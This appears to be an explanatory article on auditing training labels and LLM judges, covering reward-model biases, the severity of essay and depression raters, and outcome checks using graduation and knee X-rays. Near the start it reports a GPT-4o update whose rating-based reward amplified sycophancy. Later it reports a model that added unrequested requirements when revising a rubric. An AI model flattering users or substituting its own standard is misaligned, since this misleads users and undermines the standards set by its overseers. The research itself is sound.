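OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI writes that this feedback can favor agreeable replies and probably amplified the model's shift toward sycophancy.

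The update also included fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy, and that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting it. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put more emphasis on ratings, saying the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither statement gives results from removing one change at a time, so the share of the sycophancy due to user ratings is unknown.

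A thumbs-up also differs from a labeler's choice because users have no rubric, so someone who rewards a flattering reply is not breaking any instructions. The developer introduces the departure by treating the rating as a measure of quality.

OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. The company had no test for sycophancy, and its other automated evaluations looked good. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but their approval couldn't reveal a fault that users like. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process.

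### Reward models in 2026

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, one older and four at or near the state of the art. To test for length bias, they wrote a short correct answer, a wordy correct answer and an incorrect answer to each of a set of school mathematics problems. The older model favored wordy answers. Several of the newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Labelers' liking for long replies can't explain this, and the developers had apparently overcorrected when they curated the training data to remove the preference for length.

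The models still favored confident answers. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. Fein and colleagues reduced the length and confidence biases by finding the direction in a model's internal representation that corresponded to each and subtracting it. They also found sycophancy in these models, but it was hard to reduce this way.

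Correcting one bias can make another worse. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), sycophancy and length are linked in chatbots' replies, and earlier researchers found that a chatbot trained to exploit only one of these biases also exploited the other more. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models for biases including length, confidence and sycophancy. These tests examine finished reward models rather than the labels, so they can't show how much of each bias came from human choices.

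### Describing what a dataset rewards

A developer can examine the choices directly before training on them. Sharma and colleagues had to decide in advance which 23 features to look for. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, find the features automatically:

1. They convert both replies in a pair into embeddings and subtract one from the other, which gives a list of numbers representing how the replies differ.
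2. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each difference using a few features from a list of 32. On average, about four are active in a pair.
3. They show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong and ask it to describe the feature in words, such as "uses emojis". A second language model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and they drop the feature if the results don't match.
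4. They fit a logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changes a reply's chance of winning, holding length constant.

The first three steps don't use people's choices, so a developer can check which preferences a set of replies can reveal before paying anyone to label it.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets and found that preferences in one were often the opposite of those in another. In Anthropic's data, a reply that went along with a violent or illegal request was 14 percentage points less likely to be preferred than one that refused. On LMArena, a website where visitors vote on chatbots' replies, refusing a request lowered a reply's chance of being preferred by 31 percentage points. Jokes and an informal tone made a reply more likely to be preferred in some datasets and less likely in others. A developer who mixes such datasets may train a chatbot on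 contradictory preferences.

In the Community Alignment dataset, labelers were 34 points less likely to prefer replies that emphasized sustainability. The labelers were mostly centrist or left-leaning, and the examples suggest they disliked the topic because it was irrelevant to the question. A reward model could still learn to penalize sustainability where it is relevant.

Movva and colleagues tested whether reward models inherit voters' preference against refusals by training one model on the original LMArena data and others on versions with some votes reversed. On a standard safety test, where guessing would give 25%, the original model's accuracy was 8.9%. Reversing the 1,000 votes that most strongly involved refusals raised accuracy to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other tasks. Since the researchers changed only the votes, this is strong evidence that the votes caused the low accuracy.

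The method's features achieved only about two-thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance, and they show correlations, not causes. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. The method could therefore detect that raters preferred confident replies, but not whether those replies were wrong.

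*Inverse Constitutional AI* instead looks for a short list of written principles from which a language model can reconstruct people's choices. In Movva and colleagues' comparison, it found fewer significant preferences and missed the votes for unsafe responses on LMArena.

### Features that users may want

These methods describe what people chose, but a feature may win votes because users want it. Headings, lists and bold text raised a reply's chances of winning on LMArena by 19 points, and a reader may well find such replies easier to use. Longer replies, like longer essays, often contain more information. Most Community Alignment labelers preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Neither group is making a mistake, and a developer could let users choose the format.

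Fein and colleagues argue that a good reward model should rank a confident correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a confident wrong one last. On this view, labelers who favor confident replies depart from the rubric only when the confident reply is wrong.

The defense is much weaker when people lack information that would change their choice. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers presumably didn't want false product descriptions but failed to notice the errors. A developer could show labelers a fact-check and let them choose again. If they switched, their first choice would have been a mistake. If they still chose the flattering or false reply, the preference would be real, and the developer would have to decide whether to satisfy it. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had already made that decision for sycophancy by explicitly discouraging it in its published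 principles for model behavior.

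## Language models that score from the rubric alone

To keep any rater errors out of a scoring model, a developer could try using an LLM judge, a large language model that scores work from a prompt, usually one that includes the rubric. An LLM judge needs no scored examples from a particular pool of raters, but it may have other biases from its training text or from the human preferences its developers used to tune it.

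*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies and found that agreement between LLM judges and human raters was generally moderate to good. As with trained engines, this agreement doesn't show how strict a judge is or which features of an essay affect its scores.

### Severity in twelve LLM judges

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, gave LLM judges the checks that testing programs use on people, including the many-facet Rasch model. Twelve judges from four providers scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays. Each judge scored every essay at least three times, and Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses before collecting the scores. Here are five of the judges on the Portuguese essays, which have a scale of 0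 to 1,000:

| Judge | Average distance from human score | Correlation with human score | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 165 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 170 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 |

The most lenient and most severe judges differed by 219 points, yet all 12 correlations with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation is not affected by constant differences between scores, so Opus 4.6 could have the highest correlation and also one of the largest errors.

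The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, with one set of scores per essay and no information about the raters. Sonnet 4.6 is therefore severe by those websites' standard, which may differ from the rubric's. The 219-point spread doesn't depend on that standard, because it compares the judges with one another. On the English essays, two trained raters' averages differed by about 1% of the score range, while the judges' averages differed by 15–33%. The gap is partly due to comparing 11 judges with two people, but after Sunkavalli allowed for this, the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters'.

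Two of the hypotheses failed. Sunkavalli expected that correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with the human scores. Some judges changed rank, but the largest change in QWK was 0.029, well below the 0.107 that chance could produce. The test was too conservative to rule out small effects. Sunkavalli also expected new model versions to differ in severity but not in agreement, so that a developer tracking only agreement would miss the change. Severity changed in all five version comparisons (by 133 points between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6), but agreement also changed in four.

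It is unclear whether judges show more halo than human raters. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation between a judge's scores for separate criteria that the statistical model couldn't explain. In the planned comparison, judges scoring Portuguese essays appeared to show more halo than people scoring English ones. When the judges scored the same English essays on the same criteria as the people, the result reversed, with typical values of 0.19 and 0.37 for judges on two essay sets and 0.36 to 0.59 for the human raters. The reversal doesn't settle the question, because Sunkavalli ran the second comparison only after seeing the first result, and the same people's halo values changed a lot between the two analyses. In a separate test on six cheap models, asking for each criterion's score in a separate request roughly halved the halo, from 0.31 to 0.16.

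### Repeated scoring and calibration

An LLM judge can score the same essay many times at little cost. Nine of the 12 judges gave reproducible scores after one attempt, and the other three did after two. But on three of the four English essay sets, even the most accurate judge's scores were further from the human scores than two trained raters' scores were from each other.

Sunkavalli's variance estimates for the Portuguese essays show why repetition helps so little. Differences in severity between judges had a variance of 4,048, and judges' different reactions to particular essays and topics added 3,716. Random variation between one judge's repeated scores, the only part that repetition can remove, had a variance of 1,877, about 19% of the total. Averaging across judges removes more, but the 12 judges' scores were on average 88 points below the human scores, and averaging would not correct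 that.

Calibration adjusts for the offset directly. The developer has people score a set of "anchor" essays, calculates how far their scores are above or below the judge's on average, and adds that difference to all the judge's scores. In Sunkavalli's tests on other essays, the judges' typical error fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100.

More anchors would barely reduce the error. If a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 159 points around its own offset, the typical error after calibration with n anchors should be 159 × √(1 + 1/n). For 10, 30 and 100 anchors, this gives 167, 162 and 160, which match the observed values. The remaining 159 points come from other differences between the judge's and the human scores on individual essays, including random error in the human scores.

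These differences affect which essays pass. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on their human scores but failed when Nova Lite judged them. Calibration with 100 anchors reduced this to 10%, but wrong passes rose from 1% to 16%. A single offset also can't correct for severity that varies with essay quality. On two of the four English sets, all 11 judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, while on another set the pattern was mostly reversed.

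Calibration also makes the judge as lenient or strict as the people who scored the anchors. If they were 40 points too generous, the calibrated judge will be too. But adding a constant to every score passes on only their average departure from the rubric. If they gave 40 extra points to long essays and half of the anchors were long, every essay would gain 20 points and the judge's ranking would not change. Fine-tuning the judge on their scores could teach it to give long essays extra points.

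Smaller offsets require more anchors. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* reports that five essays were usually enough to detect the offset on a set of English learners' essays, where models often scored a full point too low on a five-point scale. On another set, detecting one model's offset of only about 0.05 points took as many as 1,460 essays. A calibration also may not carry over to a different rubric. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five separate ones, some judges' severity shifted by more than half a standard deviation.

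### Ratings of depression

In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) tested how much a score depends on the choice of judge and prompt, using 189 interviews with adults. Before the interview, each adult had completed the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that covers eight symptoms of depression, each scored from 0 to 3. A total of 10 or more counts as a positive screen.

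Lin combined 11 open models with five instructions, several answer formats and scoring methods, and either the whole conversation or only the participant's words. This gave 880 "raters", each of which scored every interview. For the raters that summed eight symptom scores, the variance broke down as follows:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Stable differences between participants | 10.5% |
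| Choice of model | 30.0% |
| Models' different reactions to the answer format | 15.8% |
| Models' different scoring of particular participants | 8.1% |
| Everything else | 35.6% |

In 86 new interviews, the choice of model mattered about twice as much as the person interviewed, with shares of 26.2% and 13.0%.

These shares depend on which raters Lin included. The models had at most 21 billion parameters, some had only one or two billion, and none wrote out its reasoning before answering, so the best current models may do better. Still, the model's share stayed well above the participants' when Lin used only one neutral instruction and one answer format. The result doesn't hold for every task. In Sunkavalli's study, differences between essays and topics made up 60% of the variance and differences in judges' severity only 17%.

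Lin's most useful finding for an auditor is that raters' internal consistency had almost no correlation with how well they ranked people who screened positive above people who didn't (0.02, and −0.06 in the new interviews). Internal consistency measures whether a rater's eight symptom scores rise and fall together, and it was high, with a median of 0.91 out of 1. A model with a strong halo will look consistent whether or not its overall impression is right. Among raters built on the same model, though, the more consistent ones tended to rank people better.

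Agreement between differently worded prompts was a better guide, with a correlation of 0.71. It could identify fragile raters, but choosing the version of each model most stable under rewording worked no better than using a sensible default.

Lin also tried calibration. Among raters that ranked people reasonably well, any two gave opposite screening decisions for 40% of participants. Resetting each rater's threshold using questionnaire results from 40 people cut this to 20% and raised accuracy from 61% to 75%. The remaining disagreement came from differences in how the raters ranked people, which a new threshold doesn't change.

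When every rater had to flag the same number of people, two raters differed on 18% of participants, while a rater and the questionnaire differed on 24%. Lin takes this as a sign that the raters departed from the questionnaire in shared ways. Some of these departures may not be mistakes, since participants could report symptoms on the questionnaire that never came up in the interview.

### Essays by Asian American students

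An LLM judge can also treat groups differently without learning to do so from raters' scores. *The Hechinger Report* describes a 2024 draft by Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS, who had GPT-4o score 13,121 argumentative essays by American students in grades 8 to 12. GPT-4o was given the human raters' six-point guide but no scored examples. Neither GPT-4o nor the raters were told the students' race.

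GPT-4o's scores averaged 2.8, compared with 3.7 for the human raters. For Asian American students, GPT-4o averaged 3.2 and the human raters 4.3, a gap of 1.1 points, compared with about 0.9 for white, Black and Hispanic students. Johnson and Zhang don't know the cause.

The extra penalty could come from how GPT-4o used the scale. It gave only three 6s, while the human raters gave 732, and Asian American students had the highest average human scores. If GPT-4o's scores were spread only two-thirds as widely as the human scores, a group 0.6 points above the human average would be only 0.4 points above GPT-4o's average, which would account for the whole extra penalty. But this calculation uses only group averages, and GPT-4o might also have reacted to something in the students' writing. Comparing GPT-4o's scores across groups for essays that careful experts had scored equally would help separate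 the two explanations.

Older engines sometimes erred in the other direction. A 2012 study found that e-rater tended to score students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher than human raters did on the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. One possible reason is that some students had memorized well-structured paragraphs, which human raters noticed were off-topic. The two groups of students are very different, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-4o reversed e-rater's bias. In both cases, though, the model's scores differed from the human scores, so neither gap can be explained simply by the model copying the raters.

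Including sample essays in the prompt may not make a model's scores cover the same range as human scores. In The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, researchers gave ChatGPT a sample essay for each score and the percentage of essays that received that score, but its scores still covered a different range.

### Whether judges follow the criteria

A judge may not apply the rubric in its prompt. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* by reversing the scale, so that 1 meant "excellent" instead of 5, and leaving the criteria unchanged. They converted the new scores back to the original scale and compared them with the original scores. Since judges don't always repeat their scores, they also ran the original prompt twice. On a set of news summaries, GPT-4o mini gave the same score 90% of the time when the original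 prompt was repeated, but only 65% of the time when the scale was reversed. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86% and 82%. Across seven judges and five datasets, reversal lowered agreement by more than two percentage points in 30 of 35 combinations.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a harsher test that reversed the meaning of criteria for chatbots' replies about health. The judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for one chatbot and 32.2% for another. Some of the unchanged verdicts could be right, depending on how the criterion was reversed. For example, a reply that never mentions doctors fails both "advises seeing a doctor" and "advises against seeing a doctor".

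Judges can follow a rubric closely when it leaves little to interpret. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that when judges had a detailed exam rubric, the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variance in scores, and the judges showed no bias toward long answers. Without the rubric, scores were higher and differed more from judge to judge. Nearly all of the rubric's benefit came from the official answer it contained. An essay rubric has no official answer, so it leaves much more for the judge to interpret.

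A detailed rubric can also expose differences between scoring models. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (Baek, Hur and Kim, 2026), four models scored diabetes treatment recommendations from 0 to 100. Without a rubric, the average score was between 74 and 78 on all seven questions. With a rubric written for each patient, the averages ranged from 27 to 66, and the gap between better and worse recommendations was 1.8 to 5.1 times as large. The models gave similar scores to one another without the rubric, and differences between them appeared when they used it. The rubric's content may not explain the whole effect, because the scoring method also changed from one overall number to a score for each element.

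Following a rubric closely is a problem if the rubric is wrong. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a model revised a handwritten checklist and added requirements that were not part of the task, and the share of correct work that passed fell from 97% to 6%. A developer who lets a model revise the rubric may replace the intended standard with the model's own.

Adding rubric text to the prompt can raise or lower a model's agreement with human raters. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, adding full descriptions of each score level raised one model's QWK from 0.53 to 0.60 when it gave a single overall score. On the learners' essays, which had six separate scores, the same addition lowered QWK from 0.32 to 0.24. The model may have processed the longer prompt less accurately, or the raters may not have followed the written descriptions closely.

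The same model may also have used essay length as a shortcut of its own. Its scores for the learners' essays correlated with length at 0.33, compared with 0.18 for the human scores. On the essays with overall scores, the human scores correlated more strongly with length than the model's did, so a developer can't assume that either the model or the raters will always rely on length less.

### Checking labels with an LLM judge

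An LLM judge can still be useful in a label audit because it hasn't trained on the labels being audited. It can score the whole training set, and if its scores are all too high or too low by the same amount, comparisons between groups of essays aren't affected. If the labels average 0.2 points above the judge's scores for short essays and 0.7 points above for long ones, length is worth investigating. The auditor could compare months in the same way to look for drift, as long as the model version stays fixed.

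A judge can also flag individual labels for expert review. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), a panel of LLMs caught 97.4% of the translation errors that a human expert had marked, but only 64.5% of the translations it flagged contained an error by the expert's standard. The study deliberately used a set of 500 translations with many errors. If only 5% of translations had errors and the panel performed equally well, about one flag in seven would be correct. Reviewing only the flagged translations would still be quicker than reviewing them all, but correcting labels automatically would change many correct ones.

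A disagreement can't show which score is wrong because the difference contains both sides' errors. With random error left out,

label − judge's score = raters' departure − judge's departure

If human ratings exceed the judge's scores by half a point more on long essays than on short ones, the raters may be rewarding length or the judge may be penalizing it. If both reward length equally, length won't make their scores differ, so an auditor who reviews only disagreements will miss the problem.

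Adding more LLM judges doesn't solve this if they depart from the rubric in the same ways. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three LLMs with Jev, a model that chooses from a list of permitted answers without writing any text. On learners' essays, agreement measured by quadratic weighted kappa averaged 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and human labels. When Jev was most confident and disagreed with the label, the LLMs gave the same answer as Jev 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

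Rao and Callison-Burch count these cases as errors, but in some of them the labels could be wrong. The judges gave lower scores than the human raters on six of the seven datasets with graded criteria, and Rao and Callison-Burch note that unwritten conventions among the raters could produce this pattern. The judges also used a new version of each rubric, while the raters had worked from the original instructions.

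Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, found a similar shared difference in ratings of hate speech, where all nine LLMs in their main comparison flagged hateful features more readily than the median human rater. The LLMs also agreed well with one another about violent content, even though they didn't use that question's answer options in a consistent order of seriousness. Sachdeva and Boudol conclude that a set of questions shown to work for human raters may not work for LLMs.

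Sometimes the rubric doesn't settle which score is right. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an answer on a Thai bar exam that reached the correct result without naming the relevant section of the law. Three human examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8 points because they read the grading rules differently, and the rules don't say which reading is correct. Three LLM judges gave it a score in between, crediting the reasoning but deducting points for the missing section number. The judges agreed with one another, but only the examining body can decide how many points to deduct for the omission.

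## College essays and knee X-rays checked against outcomes

When raters and an LLM judge disagree, their scores alone can't show which is closer to the construct, but an outside criterion sometimes can. Such a criterion is an outcome that the construct should predict and that the raters didn't help produce, such as whether a student later graduates. If raters share a habit unrelated to both the construct and the outcome, it will make their scores less predictive of the outcome.

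In the earlier worked example, raters gave the score q + 0.5l + e, where q is quality, l is length and e is random error. Suppose quality has a correlation of 0.5 with some later outcome, and length has none. An ideal model trained on raters who ignore length would correlate with the outcome at 0.50, and one trained on raters who reward length at 0.89 × 0.5, or 0.45. A developer who saw only the 0.45 couldn't tell that anything was wrong, because outcomes have many causes and nobody knows in advance how well perfect scores would predict them. Outcomes are therefore more informative when a developer can compare how well two sets of labels for the same work predict them.

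### College application essays

Lira, Gardner and colleagues (2023) had two such sets in *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions*. They used 309,594 applications to American colleges from 2008–09, each with an essay of up to 150 words about a job or an out-of-school activity. For 3,131 of the essays, human raters marked whether the applicant showed each of seven qualities: prosocial purpose (wanting to help others), leadership, teamwork, learning, perseverance, intrinsic motivation and goal pursuit.

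Five research assistants practiced until they agreed closely with the researchers who had written the criteria. One assistant rated most essays, and two rated a subset of 206. Separately, 36 admissions officers read definitions and examples and tried one practice essay before they started rating. Two officers rated each essay. Lira and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on each group's ratings, training a separate model for each quality. They used these models to score the other 306,463 essays and looked up which students had earned a bachelor's degree within six years of starting college.

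The table shows the link with graduation as an AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen graduate gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen non-graduate. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Each prediction combines all seven qualities.

| | Research assistants | Admissions officers |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two people | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Correlation between model and people | 0.74 | 0.60 |
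| AUC of human ratings, 3,131 essays | 0.565 | 0.587 |
| AUC of model scores, 3,131 essays | 0.574 | 0.603 |
| AUC of model scores, 306,463 essays | 0.560 | 0.576 |

The model matched the officers much better than they matched each other, which is possible because a model does not reproduce the random error in its labels. If the officers' errors were random, a perfect model could reach at most √0.28, or 0.53, against one officer's ratings, which is below this model's 0.60. The limit against the average of two officers' ratings is about 0.66, so 0.60 is plausible if the comparison combined both officers' ratings.

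The models trained on the officers' labels predicted graduation at least as well as those trained on the assistants' labels, even though the assistants' labels had clearly higher agreement. Lira and colleagues conclude that more reliable ratings are not always more valid.

It is unclear why the officers' labels did so well. The assistants may have agreed with each other by relying on obvious signs, while the officers drew on experience with applicants. The officers may instead have responded to how well an essay was written, which could predict graduation without being evidence of perseverance or teamwork. The officers' set also had two ratings for every essay, which gave the models more to learn from.

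The link with graduation is weak in either case. About 78% of the students graduated. In the regression on the officer-trained scores, students had about an 82% chance if they were one standard deviation above average in prosocial purpose, the strongest predictor, and average in everything else. Roughly half of that advantage disappeared when Lira and colleagues controlled for test scores, demographics and out-of-school activities, though six of the seven qualities still predicted graduation (five of seven for the assistant-trained scores). This is weak evidence against the labels, because graduation also depends on whether students can pay tuition and how well their schools prepared them, and no rating of a 150-word essay could capture much of that.

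### Results by demographic group

The models matched the assistants' ratings about equally well for women (0.74) and men (0.73). Across all groups and qualities, 13% of comparisons showed a significant difference for the assistants' models and 9% for the officers'. About half of these differences favored the disadvantaged group. The scores differed between groups by only 0.05 or 0.06 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.38 for standardized tests.

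Prosocial purpose was an exception. Both groups of raters found it more often in women's essays, and the models scored women about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on it than men. Lira and colleagues cite other research in which women were more prosocial than men, so the raters may have been right. But the raters may also have expected women to be helpful and read the essays accordingly.

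The graduation data can't easily settle this. The scores predicted graduation equally well in every group, but a constant bonus for women would not have changed that result, because adding the same amount to every woman's score doesn't affect the relationship between score and graduation among women.

### Knee X-rays and reported pain

An outside criterion can also expose a fault in the rubric. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) discusses a 2021 study by Emma Pierson and colleagues of knee osteoarthritis, a disease that wears down the joint. Radiologists grade its severity from an X-ray on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, from 0 to 4. Black patients in the United States report more pain than other patients with the same grade, which might suggest that the extra pain comes from something outside the knee, such as stress.

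Pierson and colleagues suspected that the grade was missing something inside the knee. They trained a neural network to predict each patient's own pain report, a score from 0 to 100, from the X-ray. The training and development data came from 2,877 patients, and they tested the network on 1,295 others. They then measured how far the gap in pain between groups shrank when they compared patients with equal severity, using either the radiologists' grade or the network's prediction as the measure of severity:

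| Groups compared | Gap in pain score (points) | Share explained by standard grade | Share explained by network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 8% | 30% |

For race, controlling for the grade reduced the gap from 10.6 points to 9.7, while controlling for the network's prediction reduced it to 6.1.

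As a technical check, the researchers also trained a network to reproduce the radiologists' grade, and it accounted for 87% of the variance in the grade. This is excellent by the usual standards of automated scoring, but even a perfect copy of the grade would explain only 9% of the racial gap in pain. More careful grading on the same scale would not fix this if the scale leaves out the relevant damage. Physicians developed the scale decades ago in white British populations, and it may miss some physical causes of pain in other patients.

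The network was apparently not simply weighting the known signs of disease better than the grade does. It predicted pain just as strongly after the researchers controlled for the grade and 18 other features that radiologists record, such as bony growths and narrowing of the joint.

Grote and Keeling object that Pierson and colleagues assume the causes of the pain lie inside the knee without giving a causal explanation. Nobody knows which features of the X-ray the network uses, and reported pain serves as the study's ground truth, although stress or a physically demanding job can also affect what patients report. The objection is fair, but the network's only input was the X-ray, so stress could affect its predictions only through something visible in the image.

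The network may have recognized patients' race from the X-ray and learned that Black patients report more pain, which would let it explain part of the racial gap in pain without detecting any damage. But Pierson and colleagues showed that it still predicted pain among patients of the same race, income and education. They also retrained it without any Black patients, so that it couldn't directly learn a link between race and pain. This version explained about a fifth of the gap, 2.3 times as much as the standard grade did. Versions trained on equally large but diverse sets explained an average of 4.9 times as much as the standard grade. The difference could come from types of damage that are more common in Black patients, or partly from recognizing race.

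The standard grade may adequately describe certain visible changes in the joint, but it seems to miss much of the damage that causes pain. This matters because patients with higher grades are more likely to get surgery. In a simulation, replacing the grade with the network's prediction raised the share of Black patients' knees that were potentially eligible for surgery from 11% to 22%. The study didn't test whether surgery would relieve those patients' pain.

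### Tutors' written answers

Some outside criteria, unlike graduation, are available the same day. *Beyond Agreement* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025) describes a check that used trainee tutors. The trainees wrote what they would say in a given situation, such as when a student makes a mistake in mathematics, and also answered multiple-choice questions about the same skill. The multiple-choice questions have an answer key, so their scores don't depend on any rater's judgment of the written answers.

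The multiple-choice results correlated at 0.42 with human scores for the written answers, at 0.41 with GPT-4o's scores and at 0.48 with those of LearnLM, a Google model designed for education. The difference of 0.06 between LearnLM and the humans is too small to show that LearnLM scored better. With fewer than 90 trainees, it would be only about one standard error even if LearnLM's scores and the human scores correlated at 0.8 with each other. Thomas and colleagues call LearnLM and the humans comparable and recommend combining this check with others.

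The criterion is also rather similar to what it is used to check. Trainees who have worked out which answers the course rewards can do well on both kinds of question, whether or not they could help a real student. Choosing a good reply from a list is also easier than thinking of one.

Thomas, Abijuru Kamikazi and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Assessment of Human Tutors*, compared tutors' scores on training lessons with their performance in real tutoring. The 86 undergraduates tutored middle-school students in mathematics online and completed six short lessons, each on one tutoring skill. Tutors who scored one standard deviation higher on a lesson scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on the same skill in transcripts of their sessions. Correlations for individual skills ranged from 0.28 for giving praise to −0.02 for reacting to errors. Average scores on many of the skills were high, which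 left little room for a stronger link.

Written answers predicted the transcript scores better than multiple-choice answers did. However, the transcript scores are not a fully independent check on the scoring of the written answers, because the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored both. If it gave higher scores for certain phrases, tutors who used those phrases would do well on both, and that alone would raise the correlation. Having people score a sample of the transcripts would help, but the researchers could compare Gemini with human raters on only ten.

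### Shortcuts that predict the outcome

Even a fully independent outcome can favor the wrong labels. In the worked example, length had no correlation with the outcome. Suppose instead that the correlation is 0.3, perhaps because students who type fast also do well in college, while quality still has a correlation of 0.5. The model that rewards length then correlates with the outcome at (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3)/√1.25, or 0.58, while the model that measures only quality stays at 0.50. In this example, any correlation above about 0.12 between length and the outcome makes the worse labels look better.

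Lira and colleagues trained a model on the college essays to predict graduation directly, without any ratings. It predicted graduation better than the models trained on admissions officers' ratings did in the same test (AUC 0.626 versus 0.568), but it doesn't measure leadership or perseverance. Its predictions might also partly reflect family income, because an earlier study found that the content and style of application essays correlated more strongly with household income than SAT scores did.

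*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that detected hip fractures from X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. The same kind of network could also identify almost perfectly which scanner had taken an image, and could often predict correctly whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority. Such details predict fractures because hospitals handle patients differently when they suspect a fracture.

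To find out what the model relied on, Badgeley and colleagues chose test patients without fractures who resembled those with fractures in other respects:

| Test patients matched on | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All of these and hospital variables such as the scanner | 0.52 |

With all the variables matched, the model did no better than chance. Another group's fracture model kept an AUC of 0.99 in the same kind of test, although there were fewer variables to match. Matching can therefore distinguish a model that detects fractures from one that mostly detects the circumstances around them.

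A developer could test essay labels in the same way, by comparing graduates with non-graduates who had similar family incomes and test scores and wrote essays of similar length. But matching can also remove real differences in essay quality. If good essays are longer because they contain more ideas, comparing only essays of equal length will make valid labels look worse than they are.

The judgments under study may also have influenced the outcome. College admissions officers read these essays in 2009. If they favored confident writers and admitted them to colleges where nearly everyone graduates, confidence would predict graduation even if it did not help students graduate. An analysis should therefore control for each college's graduation rate, as Lira and colleagues did in a supplementary check.

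A stronger check would change the behavior the labels reward and see whether the outcome changes. Thomas and colleagues describe a study of Tutor CoPilot, an AI system that suggests teaching strategies to tutors during a session. Tutors with access used strategies that experts recommend, such as asking guiding questions, more often, and their students mastered more of the material. The study didn't link each strategy to students' gains, so it supports the strategies as a set more than the label for any one of them.

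A model that predicts well on past data can still misjudge unusual work. For example, the essay model treated "I donated heroin to the children's shelter" as very strong evidence of prosocial purpose. Few applicants in 2008 would have written anything like it, so the mistake could hardly affect the correlation with graduation. Lira and colleagues also warn that applicants who know a model will score them may write what it rewards, perhaps with a chatbot's help. Researchers would then need to recheck the link with graduation on the new essays and wait another six years or more for the results.

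## How to audit a set of training labels

Outcomes such as graduation take years to arrive, and a lot of scored work never leads to one. A developer can still check the labels by having experts rescore a sample more carefully than the original raters did, and then looking for patterns in the differences. The steps are:

1. Restate each rubric criterion as something a reader can check.
2. List the departures that raters may be making, and choose a measurable feature for each.
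3. Draw a random sample of the labeled work, plus an extra sample of disputed labels.
4. Have experts score both samples without seeing the labels, with a written reason for each criterion.
5. Subtract the experts' scores from the labels, and test whether the suspected features predict the difference.
6. Relabel, adjust, reweight or discard labels, depending on the cause.
7. Retrain the model and run the same test on its scores.

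### Checkable criteria and suspected departures

A criterion such as "develops ideas thoroughly" makes it easy for a reader to reward length without noticing. A checkable version might be "gives at least two reasons for its claim, each with a relevant explanation." Criteria that are easier to count can leave out part of what the score is meant to measure, so the people responsible for the rubric should approve the new wording and keep a separate judgment for anything that can't be counted.

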